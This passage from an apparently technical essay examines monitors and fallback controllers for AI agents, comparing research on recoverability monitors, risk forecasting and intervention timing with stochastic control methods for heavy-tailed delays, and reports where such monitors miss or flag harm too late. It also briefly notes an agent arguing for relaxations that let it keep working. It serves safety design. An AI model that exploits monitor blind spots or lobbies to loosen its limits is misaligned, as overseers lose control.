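(1 − γ) × margin + γ × min(margin, best score from the next state),

where the margin is the distance to failure after the action and γ is 0.99. (The driving version adds a term for reaching the goal.) The minimum carries a future crash back to earlier actions. If every action in the next state has a negative score, the action that led there gets a negative score too, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

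In the driving test, the model read a description of a car's position and surroundings and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car couldn't slow down. The table shows what happened when each trained policy drove the whole way.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |

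ReGuard loses about eight percentage points of success by working from text. More seriously, its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback could not avoid a failure. It would have approved the other 44% as recoverable.

Yet the same monitor was almost never too strict. It rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best available fallback, which had full access to the state, could have kept the car safe. Its scores more closely match the situations an excellent driver could rescue than those ReGuard itself could rescue. It has learned something close to the viable set, but a monitor should be trained to recognize the smaller recoverable set. A natural remedy would be to start the finished fallback from many states, record where it fails, and retrain the monitor on those results.

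ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and it needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to failure. Such simulators exist for driving, but someone would have to build one for an agent that works across a company's email, files and suppliers. The simulator's mistakes would then carry over to the fallback. Baheri and Wei's method needs no simulator, but it assumes a working fallback already exists.

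### Why checking the next step is too late

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Used alone, it could only stop the driving agent, and it had the lowest failure rate of any guardrail they tested on that agent. But stopping meant ending the simulation just before the crash, when a real car would have kept moving. The share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than with no guardrail.

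Giving this monitor a good fallback, which reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, still hardly improved success. Suppose a car needs three steps of turning to avoid an obstacle. A monitor that looks one step ahead raises the alarm when only one step is left, which is too late for any fallback to avoid it. ReGuard did better because its monitor had learned from the outcomes of whole recoveries, so it tended to hand over control while turning could still help.

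The shopping test shows the same effect in a task that involves no motion. An agent has to get a cart under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. An agent that uses its removals on cheap items can be left with too few to get under $50, even though each removal lowers the total and so looks harmless. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

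### Forecasting a violation

A monitor can also intervene when the agent seems likely to do harm soon. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies agents whose steps look harmless one at a time, such as reading customer records, summarising them and emailing the result outside the company. After each step, fixed rules assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone.

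The probabilities of agents moving from each risk level to each other level were estimated from 285 recorded runs. Raising this matrix of probabilities to the power h gives the chance of a violation within h steps. A level is called a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. In communication tasks, that chance was 85.1% from "mild" risk and 96.9% from "elevated" risk. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every level.

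The resulting monitor caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised a false alarm in 38.2% of the safe runs.

The type of task may explain nearly all of these results. In the full set of 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, and 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of 186 violations, or 96.8%. It would also have flagged 20 of 171 safe runs, or 11.7%. Both percentages are almost the same as the monitor's.

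The labels may also exaggerate the danger of communication tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their rules detect when an agent sends an email after reading sensitive data but don't check what the email contains. An agent that removed the customers' details before sending the email would still count as a violator.

The term "point of no return" is misleading here too, because the 96.9% is a forecast of what an unsupervised agent will do. A monitor can still prevent the leak by blocking the email at the last moment. But after nine steps of the migration, blocking no longer helps, however well the agent behaves from then on. A forecast is useful for deciding when to watch more closely or call a person, but it can't replace a check that the fallback still works.

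A forecast also depends on the agent that produced the logs. Baheri and Wei estimate what the environment does after each call and then assume the worst about the agent's choices. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate probabilities that reflect both the environment's responses and the habits of one model, Claude Sonnet. They found similar patterns in 19 runs with the smaller Claude Haiku, but that is a small sample from a closely related model. A company that replaces its agent should estimate the probabilities again.

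### Choosing the alarm threshold

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also learns probabilities from recorded runs, but it describes each state with yes-or-no facts chosen for the task. Its monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. A higher threshold gives earlier warnings and more false alarms.

In simulated driving, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds in advance with a threshold of 0.3 and raised no false alarms. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe run, so the extra time has no value.

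Even at 0.3, the warnings varied widely. Before one collision the monitor gave 0.34 seconds of warning. A car at 50 km/h travels almost five metres in that time, well short of its braking distance. In a red-light scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, while a single check takes about 0.1 seconds. The monitor detected every violation in advance, but a warning helps only if it leaves enough time for both the check and the fallback.

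For a simulated household robot, Wang and colleagues compared halting the agent with adding a warning to its instructions and letting it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the same threshold, warning the robot preserved far more of its usefulness than halting it did, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. A warning relies on the agent to correct itself, so it is a good first response only while a real fallback is still available. Halting can also fail. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on, and halting it there would leave the stove burning.

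Each model was learned from only 30 runs. The paper's own analysis shows that keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at least 185 runs in driving and 530 in the household. The thresholds may still be useful settings, but a threshold of 0.9 can't be taken as a 90% chance of safety.

### Teaching a monitor when to intervene

A monitor that intervenes too early stops harmless work. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, train a language model to time its interventions using three marked steps in each unsafe run: the first sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which an intervention still prevents the harm. These can coincide. The model chooses whether to continue, ask a question or stop, and its reward depends on the stage:

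| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the rule-breaking step, if harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking becomes less valuable as the harm approaches, because an answer may come too late. The schedule also discourages stopping at the first hint of trouble, when a question might resolve the uncertainty.

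Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of the model on recorded runs. The smaller one failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe runs and interrupted 20.0% of safe ones. The larger one failed in 21.7% of unsafe runs but interrupted 25.2% of safe ones. Another monitor, ShieldAgent, failed in only 4.7% of unsafe runs but interrupted almost two thirds of safe ones.

Counting detections without considering when they occurred can hide failures. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs at some point but only 24.4% before the harm. In a subset of 1,260 unsafe runs where a monitor had at least one chance to intervene before the harmful step, the larger StepSafe model first intervened at the harmful step in 29.3% of runs and missed 10.9%.

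Gu and colleagues count an intervention at the last possible step as a success because it prevents the harm and interrupts little else. This is reasonable when blocking one action is enough, as it is for an email. But intervening that late leaves no time for a fallback that is slow or might need a second attempt. Their measure counts an intervention two or more steps before the harm as early, even though a rollback may need that much time.

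GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, chose the marked steps by reading each complete run and looking for the action that caused the harm. This method could easily pick the wrong step in the migration, because the ninth conversion step looks exactly like the eighth and nothing visibly fails until the window closes. To train a monitor for such a task, a designer would have to calculate the last safe step from how long the rollback takes, and move it earlier whenever the rollback gets slower.

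## What to do when disturbances have no upper limit

The approval rule requires the fallback to work after every disturbance that can occur. If disturbances have no upper limit, almost no action passes. Suppose the rollback in the database migration can run late by any amount, although long delays are rare. Even after a single step, a long enough delay would make the rollback miss the deadline. A monitor that follows the rule therefore blocks the first step, and the company never converts its database.

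The designer has to accept some risk to get anything done. Suppose the rollback runs 2 minutes late on average, and the chance of a delay longer than d minutes is e^(−d/2).

| Steps completed | Minutes to spare | Chance that a rollback started now finishes late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 7 | 11 | 1 in 245 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 in 7 |

Each step multiplies the risk by about 33. With heavy-tailed delays, extra minutes would reduce the risk much less. A company might accept a 1 in 245 risk of a late rollback on a single night. But if it had to roll back from seven steps every night, the chance of at least one late rollback in 1,000 nights would be about 98%.

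### Why limited force is never enough

For a controller with limited force, enough time turns even a tiny risk into near certainty. Take a machine that balances a pole. At each step the pole's lean grows by half, the motor corrects it by at most 5 degrees in either direction, and a disturbance adds to the result:

new lean = 1.5 × old lean + correction + disturbance.

Without any force, a pole leaning at 10 degrees would reach 15 at the next step, and full force keeps it at exactly 10. Beyond 10 degrees, the lean keeps growing even at full force, and only a chance disturbance in the other direction could stop the pole from falling.

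Now suppose the lean is anywhere between 0 and 10 degrees. The motor can take off at most 5, so a disturbance of more than 15 degrees leaves the pole beyond recovery, whatever the controller does. The same holds in reverse for a pole leaning the other way. Let p be the probability of such a disturbance at each step, and assume that disturbances are independent and equally likely in both directions. If they have no upper limit, p is greater than zero. The chance that the pole has stayed within 10 degrees for n steps is then at most

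(1 − p)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is one in a million and the machine takes ten steps a second, this chance is at most 37% after 28 hours and below 1% after six days.

A longer planning horizon or a better optimiser can't change this, because the argument applies to any choice of corrections. A stronger motor makes p smaller but not zero.

The argument assumes that disturbances can do harm in every state, which isn't always true. A pole lying on the floor can't fall over, and a delay can't leave a database half-converted if the conversion hasn't started. An oversight system can therefore limit its total risk by spending only a short time in exposed states and then returning to a resting state. This works for a database migration but not for a power grid, which has to keep running.

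In *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) review earlier proofs of recursive feasibility under unbounded disturbances. They find that each proof relaxes either the state from which the controller plans or the limits it must respect.

### Assuming a worst case anyway

The simplest response is to assume a bound anyway. Chen and Doerschel (2026) do this in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* because recursive feasibility is, in their words, "generally unattainable" without one.

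Even when disturbances are bounded, Chen and Doerschel need further conditions because their limits are chance constraints, requirements that may fail with at most a stated probability. A plan that respects a limit 95% of the time may lead, the other 5% of the time, to a state from which no plan works. They require the rest of the plan to meet its chance constraints after every possible first disturbance. This protects the next round of planning but not the one after it, so they add the same requirement for the first two disturbances, the first three, and so on to the end of the plan. The system must end the plan in a terminal set that works for every disturbance within the bound. They acknowledge that these conditions can add a lot of computation.

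The resulting guarantee doesn't cover disturbances beyond the bound, so a cautious designer will want to set the bound high. *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger, 2023) examines a method that uses probabilities for the next disturbance but assumes the worst for all later ones. It shows that raising the bound while the typical disturbance stays the same size makes the method more conservative without limit. In the migration, an assumed maximum delay of 11 minutes allows seven steps, 25 minutes allows five, and an hour allows none.

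### Planning from where the system should be

Other methods don't assume a bound on disturbances. Some plan from the measured state when a plan exists from there, and otherwise from the state that the last plan predicted. The rest of the last plan still works from the predicted state, so the controller always has a plan. But as Knaup and Tsiotras point out, when the controller uses the predicted state, it discards its latest information just after something unusual has happened.

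*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a more systematic version. The method splits the state into a planned course, which follows the model without disturbances, and an error, the difference between the real state and the planned one. A fixed correction rule keeps shrinking the error while disturbances add to it. The limits apply only to the planned course, and the controller tightens them to leave room for the error. The controller uses measurements to rank plans by how well they suit the real state, but not to rule any out, which is why the paper calls the feedback indirect.

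Suppose the pole's motor applies one degree of correction for each degree of error. Apart from new disturbances, the error then halves at every step, since 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the error stays within about 1.9 degrees 90% of the time. To keep the real lean within 10 degrees with 90% probability, the planned lean must stay within 8.1 degrees. This condition doesn't depend on the disturbances that actually occur, so the old plan, shifted forward by one step, always meets it.

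Hewing and colleagues prove that if a plan exists at the start, then a plan exists at every later step, and the real state stays within its limits at each step with at least the required probability, as calculated from the starting state.

The second result applies to each step separately. In one of the paper's examples, a heating system has to keep rooms between 20 and 23.5 °C with at least 90% probability at any given time. It could meet this requirement and still let the rooms get too cold at some point every week. That is tolerable when the limit is only about comfort, but not when the system must never cross it.

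Now suppose a disturbance of 15 degrees hits an upright pole. The planned lean is still zero, so the optimiser still finds a plan and the controller still counts as feasible. But the correction rule requires 15 degrees of correction and the motor supplies only 5, so the lean grows to 1.5 × 15 − 5 = 17.5 degrees and the pole is falling. The motor's limit breaks the assumption that errors keep halving. The fall doesn't contradict the proofs, which allow the correction to exceed its limit with a small probability. Hewing and colleagues note that hard limits generally require bounded disturbances.

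*Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) does allow hard limits on the inputs. In the basic version of its method, every round of planning has the same constraints, calculated from the starting state and the inputs so far, so the previous plan always satisfies them, whatever disturbances have occurred. The practical version requires the real state to stay close to the planned course with the required probability, for any permitted inputs. The pole doesn't meet this condition for long, because its errors grow by half at every step unless the motor responds to them.

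A wrong model weakens indirect feedback too. Hewing and colleagues simulated a moving object whose speed had to stay within a limit with at least 80% probability at each step. With a correct model, the violation rate at the worst step was 8.0%. When the actuator had only a fifth of the strength the controller assumed, the rate rose to 19.8%. A method that planned from the measured state whenever it could had a rate of 11.0%, but its average cost was 60% higher. Adding a penalty for violations predicted from the measured state cut the rate for indirect feedback to 11.3% and raised its cost by 28%. The proofs still hold with this penalty if the model is correct, so there is a good case for including it.

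### The flat-tyre objection

Fiacchini and colleagues use their comparison with a flat tyre to criticise every guarantee that refers only to the starting state. They also find these methods inconsistent, because they reject a starting state if no plan exists from it, but accept the same state later by planning from an imaginary one. They argue that if planning from an imaginary state is unacceptable at the start, it should be unacceptable afterwards too.

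The guarantee from indirect feedback covers all the journeys that might follow from the same start, so the car with the puncture doesn't disprove it. A taxi company that sends out a thousand cars might expect at least 90% of them to be within their limits at any given time. That figure helps the company decide whether to run the service, but it doesn't tell a driver with a flat tyre what to do next.

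Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI agent is in the company's position and can use a guarantee calculated from the start. A monitor deciding whether to approve the agent's next action is in the driver's position, and the objection is right that it should plan from what it has just measured.

Recent work still has this limitation. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves recursive feasibility only if the first planning problem has a solution. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) offers a guarantee based on the last measured state from which a plan existed. This is closer to what a driver needs, but after a puncture, that state still predates the puncture.

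Planning from the measured state also has disadvantages. Köhler and colleagues compared indirect feedback with the worst-case method, which assumes the worst about later disturbances, and found cases where each is too cautious. Indirect feedback does worse as the required probability approaches 100%, because it keeps reserving room for large errors even when the real disturbances have been mild. The worst-case method does worse when the worst case is far more severe than a typical disturbance. Their compromise bases the guarantee on a state from up to M steps earlier, and the designer chooses M. But it assumes bounded disturbances, so it doesn't settle the dispute for unbounded ones.

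### A budget for violations

Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, always plan from the measured state. Instead of limiting the probability of a violation at each step, they limit a weighted total:

P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + … ≤ e,

where Pₖ is the probability of a violation at step k, e is the budget, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later violations count for less.

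After each step, the controller works out the last disturbance from the new measurement and adjusts the old plan to match. It then sets its new budget to the amount the adjusted plan needs, so at least one plan always fits. The budget may rise after a bad disturbance, but Yan and colleagues prove that the discounted total, averaged over everything that might happen from the start, still stays within the original limit e.

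The drawback is how little the promise covers in the long run. In their example, γ is 0.9 and e is 3.5. A system that never violated its limit in the first ten steps and then violated it at every step for ever would have a total of

0.9¹⁰ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.49,

which is within the budget. Their controller did far better in simulation, with an estimated total of 0.83, but the constraint alone doesn't rule out the bad case. The method also puts no limit on the controller's force, so the balancing machine couldn't rely on it.

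Yan and colleagues estimate violation probabilities with an inequality that works for any distribution with a known mean and variance. The inequality is conservative, which explains the gap between 0.83 and 3.5. It is unusable when disturbances have a tail index of 2 or less, because their variance is infinite.

### Relaxing the limits as little as possible

Fiacchini and colleagues address their own objection by loosening the limits when no plan satisfies them. Their controller always starts from the measured state. It multiplies the limits on the state and the inputs by two factors, each at least 1, and heavily penalizes the amount by which the larger factor exceeds 1. If no plan works within the original limits, the controller looks for one that exceeds them only slightly. The factors can grow as large as necessary, so some plan always exists.

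They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected factors return to 1 over time. This result is about the average, so in any particular run, the next large disturbance may force the controller to loosen the limits again.

Their simulated system resembles a vehicle on a straight track. Its position and speed must each stay between −40 and 40, and its acceleration between −10 and 10. From position −40 with speed 40, full braking would stop it after four steps at exactly position 40, leaving no room for disturbances. Their method has a plan from this start, but the comparison method does not.

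They then tried two starting points from which both methods had a plan, with 1,000 runs each. From position −40 with speed 37, the mean cost was 8,584 with relaxation and 11,085 with the other method. From position −30 at rest, well away from the limits, the mean costs were nearly equal at 2,951 and 2,956. Relaxation seems to matter only near the boundary.

The comparison is weaker evidence against indirect feedback than it looks. The other method switches to the predicted state when no plan exists from the measured state, so it isn't Hewing and colleagues' method. The lower-cost runs also put no limit on the first input of each plan, the only one that MPC carries out, so this controller could brake arbitrarily hard. When the researchers imposed a hard limit on that input, starting from position −40 and speed 40, the mean cost of their own method rose from 9,999 to 15,460.

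The hard limit also made the controller's predictions unreliable. The first plan gave a 99% probability that the vehicle would be back inside the controller's safe region at the third step. In 1,000 runs, the vehicle was never there at the third or fourth step, and it was there at the fifth in 97% of runs. The plan had relied on later braking that would exceed the limit when it was time to apply it. Fiacchini and colleagues acknowledge that recursive feasibility no longer holds with a hard limit on the first input. Relaxation therefore can't get around the argument about limited force, because loosening a speed limit doesn't give the vehicle stronger brakes.

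### What these methods suggest for an AI monitor

These proofs mostly concern linear systems whose disturbances have known statistics, so they don't apply to an agent that calls software tools. But each method is analogous to a way of designing a monitor.

A monitor with an assumed worst case might use 11 minutes as the longest possible delay in the migration. This limit is easy to explain and review. But someone also has to decide what the monitor does when a delay lasts 12 minutes. Otherwise, it may stop with an error, as Fink's solver did.

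Planning from a predicted state is like relying on an old approval. Suppose a manager approves seven steps at the start of the night, and the third takes 25 minutes instead of 4. After that step, 27 minutes remain and a rollback needs 9. The agent can take two more steps and still have time to roll back, but a sixth would leave 15 minutes for an 18-minute rollback. A monitor that relied on the original approval would allow the sixth step. One modelled on indirect feedback might detect the delay and tell the agent to hurry, but it wouldn't withdraw the approval. The monitor should recalculate the spare time before every step and treat the approved number of steps only as a maximum.

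A risk budget could allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of a late rollback each night. According to the table at the start of this section, the monitor would then approve six steps and refuse the seventh. It shouldn't discount later harm, since a database that breaks late in the window is just as broken as one that breaks early. Nor should it raise its own budget after a bad delay. Yan and colleagues can allow increases because their theorem accounts for them. Without such a theorem, a budget that the monitor keeps adjusting to fit the situation no longer limits the risk. If the recalculated risk is too high, the monitor should stop the agent, start the fallback and report the new figure.

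Minimum relaxation corresponds to a ranking, fixed in advance, of which requirement gives way first. Suppose a server fault costs 20 minutes just after the seventh step. Only 12 minutes are left, the rollback needs 21, and no permitted plan avoids failure. The company could have prepared for this with a list of degraded modes, which are reduced forms of service for when normal service is impossible:

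| Order | What gives way | What the oversight system does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opening time, by up to 30 minutes | Shows customers a holding page and finishes the rollback | Permission to extend the window |
| 2 | Customers' ability to make changes | Opens a read-only copy of the old database | A copy made before the first step |
| 3 | The whole service | Stays closed and calls an engineer | An engineer on call |

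Here the first mode is enough, and the site opens nine minutes late. The company never wants to give up existing customer data, so that data isn't on the list.

The ranking is stricter than the method of Fiacchini and colleagues, which penalises only the larger of its two factors and so can loosen both kinds of limit at once. With a ranking, the system relaxes the second requirement only after it has relaxed the first as far as possible. People should agree on the order before the agent starts work, because they have little time to think during an emergency, and an agent trying to finish its task may argue for whichever relaxation lets it continue.

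A ranking can only include requirements that someone can relax. The company can postpone its opening time, but it can't make the rollback run faster by ranking speed lower. The oversight system should relax requirements no more than it has to and return to normal service once the rollback is complete. It should record the nine minutes as a violation, because if it records the night as a success, the company will underestimate the risk the next time it sets the budget.

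## Setting safety margins for heavy-tailed disturbances

When rollback delays follow an exponential distribution, a slightly larger safety margin makes the database migration much safer, because every extra minute cuts the risk by the same factor. If the delays have a heavy tail instead, each extra minute cuts the risk by a smaller factor than the one before.

A delay X has tail index α if, for large x,

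P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α).

(The full definition lets C change slowly with x.) Doubling x divides the probability by about 2^α, which is 8 when the index α is 3 and 2.8 when it is 1.5. If the index is below 2, the variance is infinite. If it is 1 or below, the mean is usually infinite too, so the average of the logged delays never settles because new extremes keep pulling it up.

Suppose the rollback's delay exceeds x minutes with probability x^(−α), for any x of at least 1. To keep the risk of a late rollback at or below ε, the monitor needs a margin of at least ε^(−1/α) minutes. The migration has 60 − 7k minutes to spare after k steps, so the monitor can approve k steps only if 60 − 7k is at least ε^(−1/α).

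| Delay | Margin for a 0.1% risk | Steps allowed | Margin for a one-in-a-million risk | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 minute | 6.9 minutes | 7 | 13.8 minutes | 6 |
| Heavy-tailed, α = 3 | 10 minutes | 7 | 100 minutes | 0 |
| Heavy-tailed, α = 1.5 | 100 minutes | 0 | 10,000 minutes | 0 |

With a tail index of 1.5, a company that could keep its site closed for 160 minutes could run eight steps at a 0.1% risk. To reduce the risk to one in a million, it would have to be able to keep the site closed for a week.

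A team that has only ever seen delays of a few minutes would struggle to tell whether they follow the exponential distribution or the heavy-tailed one with an index of 3. A delay of more than 4 minutes has a 1.8% chance under the exponential distribution and a 1.6% chance under the heavy-tailed one. The difference is much larger for a delay of more than 11 minutes, which would make a rollback from seven steps late. Its chance is 1 in 60,000 under the exponential distribution and 1 in 1,331 under the heavy-tailed one.

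### One large shock, not many small ones

Suppose two independent delays add up to more than 20 minutes. Under the exponential distribution, the chance that the first delay alone exceeds 20 minutes equals the chance that both exceed 10, since e^(−20) = e^(−10) × e^(−10). Under a power law with a tail index of 3, the first delay alone exceeds 20 minutes with probability 1 in 8,000, while both exceed 10 with probability 1 in a million. The total is then much more likely to come from one long delay than from two fairly long ones.

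The same holds for longer sums. If n independent delays have the same heavy tail, then for large x

P(total > x) ≈ n × P(one delay > x),

which is also roughly the chance that the longest delay alone exceeds x. Mathematicians call this the principle of one big jump.

Cyber insurance claims have a similar pattern. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that extortion made up 5.8% of claims in the first half of 2026 but 73% of losses. Losses through vendors fell from 81.5% of the total in the first half of 2024 to 2.3% two years later because there were no vendor failures as large as the earlier ones, and the underlying exposure had not necessarily changed.

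The spare time may therefore disappear all at once. With many small delays, the monitor could see the spare time shrinking and start the rollback early, but a single 40-minute delay gives no such warning. Recalculating before every step is still worthwhile, but the margin has to be in place before a large delay occurs.

### Why better control can't remove the tail

*Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (Ye and Tang, 2026) calculates margins for a controller facing such shocks. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the tails of distributions. Like Hewing and colleagues, Ye and Tang split the state into a planned course and an error.

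They prove that linear feedback can change the scale of the error's tail, the constant C, but never its index. The pole-balancing machine shows why. Suppose its motor has no force limit and halves the error at every step. The error is then the newest disturbance, plus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. With an index of 3, a halved disturbance exceeds x with one eighth of the probability of a full one. By the principle of one big jump, these probabilities add up:

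P(error > x) ≈ (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) × C × x^(−3) = 8/7 × C × x^(−3).

A slow controller that leaves 90% of the error at each step has a factor of 3.7, compared with 8/7 for one that halves the error. No controller can get below 1, because the newest disturbance arrives before the controller can respond to it. The margin grows with the cube root of this factor, so replacing the slow controller with the halving one shrinks the margin by about a third. A perfect controller would shrink it by only another 4%.

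Writing S for the whole constant in front of x^(−α), the margin is

margin ≈ (S/ε)^(1/α),

and the approximation becomes exact as ε approaches zero. For Gaussian (normally distributed) disturbances, the margin grows roughly as √log(1/ε). Tightening the permitted risk from one in a thousand to one in a million then raises the margin by a factor of about 1.4. With a tail index of 3, the factor is 10. Methods that use only the variance need a margin proportional to 1/√ε, which grows by a factor of 32.

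### Violations that add up and cluster

These margins limit the risk at each step, but a designer usually cares about the risk over a whole run. A 0.1% risk per step adds up to about 1.2% over 12 steps.

Violations also tend to come in clusters, even when the disturbances are independent, because the effects of a large shock last. If a shock pushes the pole to 1.9 times its limit, the halving controller brings it back within the limit at the next step, whereas the sluggish one leaves it outside for seven steps. Ye and Tang measure this with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. The average cluster lasts 1/θ steps, and over N steps

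P(at least one cluster) ≈ 1 − e^(−θNε).

For the pole, θ is 1 divided by the factor calculated above, which gives 0.88 for the halving controller and 0.27 for the sluggish one.

Clustering makes separate episodes rarer because the same number of violations falls into fewer groups. The per-step limit understates the risk over a whole run because risk accumulates across steps, but clustering partly offsets this. Ye and Tang therefore replace the per-step target ε with approximately ε/(θN), which is looser than ε/N.

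Their N is the number of steps the controller plans ahead, which is 12 in both of their simulations. A machine that runs for 12,000 steps goes through 1,000 such stretches. If each stretch had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation during the run would be 63%. To keep the risk at about 0.1% over the whole run, the designer would need a margin about 1,000^(1/α) times as large, which is ten times as large when the tail index α is 3.

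### The reactor and the robot

Ye and Tang first simulated two chemical reactors in series, with disturbances that had a tail index of 3. The second reactor's temperature had to stay below a limit, with a permitted risk of 0.1% per step of exceeding it. They set the controller's target above the limit so that the controller would always push against it.

Across 40,000 steps, a controller without any margin broke the limit 48% of the time. Margins based on a Gaussian distribution reduced this to 0.72%, seven times the target. Ye and Tang's margins reduced it to 0.11%, but kept the reactor almost twice as far from the limit on average. The choice of distribution matters most when the target is strict. With a permitted risk of 1%, the two methods were much closer, at 1.52% and 0.97%.

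They then applied the correction for whole stretches, which reduced the chance that the prediction error would exceed its margin at least once in 12 steps from 0.0120 to 0.0015. The target was 0.001. Nearly all of this improvement came from dividing the risk among the 12 steps, which requires no theory of clustering. The reactor's θ was 0.92, so clustering changed the per-step target by less than a tenth.

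The second simulation had a wheeled robot drive past an obstacle 300 times.

| Margins | Runs that came too close | Average room to spare at the closest point | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32.3% | 0.02 m | 0.73 m too close |
| Heavy-tailed | 3.0% | 0.22 m | 0.42 m too close |
| Heavy-tailed, corrected for the horizon | 2.7% | 0.29 m | 0.30 m too close |

The first two rows differ greatly. The difference between 3.0% and 2.7% is nine runs against eight, which is no evidence that the correction helped. These rates are per run, so they should exceed the per-step target of 0.1%. Ye and Tang also attribute part of the excess to inaccurate estimates of the tail, which the robot's controller recomputes at every step from a limited number of simulated errors.

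Their method calculates how large a margin should be, but it doesn't guarantee that a plan will exist, because a shock larger than the margin can leave the reactor in a state from which no plan meets the tightened limit. The simulations avoid a solver failure by allowing the optimiser to exceed that limit for a heavy penalty, which is a form of relaxation. As with indirect feedback, a large shock may also require more correction than a valve or motor can supply.

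### Estimating the index from few extremes

Ye and Tang estimate the tail from data. They choose a high threshold and fit a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which disturbances exceed it. The fitted curve extends beyond the largest disturbance on record. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (2026) extrapolates the sizes of power cuts in a similar way.

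In the migration, where the power law holds from one minute upwards, the estimate is simple. The company times k rollbacks, and

estimated α = k / (sum of the natural logarithms of the delays).

The standard error of this estimate is roughly α/√k. If 20 rehearsals give an estimate of 3, the standard error is about 0.67, and a 95% range runs from about 1.7 to 4.3. Across that range, the margin required for a 0.1% risk varies from 5 minutes to almost an hour, and the number of steps the monitor could approve varies from seven down to none.

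With 400 rehearsals, the range narrows to between 2.7 and 3.3. The margin is then 8 to 13 minutes, which allows six or seven steps. But real delays rarely follow a power law across their whole range. If only the longest 5% do, the company needs 8,000 rollbacks to collect 400 useful ones, or about 22 years of nightly rehearsals. A lower threshold would supply more data, but it would include ordinary delays, which are little help in estimating the extremes.

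Ye and Tang suggest using the estimate to decide whether the tail is heavy. If the estimate doesn't settle on a finite value, the designer can return to methods for light tails. This is sensible with plenty of data, but with 20 extremes, the estimate may be unstable just because there are too few of them. The tail could still be heavy, in which case the smaller margin from light-tail methods would be unsafe.

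### What anyone has measured for AI agents

No published study appears to fit a tail index to the outages, tool delays or financial losses of deployed AI agents, but measurements of delays and outages give reason to expect heavy tails.

The best data on delays come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which recorded about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median call took 0.3 seconds, but 10% took more than 13.6 seconds and 1% took more than 3.6 minutes. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls and 85% of the total call time. A power law through the 10% and 1% points would have an index of only about 0.8. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' model calls, reports that 5% of web and API calls took more than 4.5 seconds and 1% took more than 45 seconds. A power law through those two points would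 have an index of about 0.7.

These two figures are unsuitable for the margin formula. A tail index below 1 would imply an infinite average delay, but time-outs cut real calls short. The coding data also mix very different tools, from file reads that take milliseconds to questions that stay open until a person answers. A database rollback isn't a typical tool call, so its delays need to be measured separately.

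Outages don't fit a single power law either. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied the public incident reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. About 26% of OpenAI's incidents lasted more than 3 hours, 7.7% more than 10 hours and 6.0% more than a day. The drop between 3 and 10 hours matches a power-law index of about 1, and the drop between 10 hours and a day matches an index of about 0.3. Some of the longest durations may include time engineers spent monitoring a fix, since an incident ends only when the provider declares it resolved.

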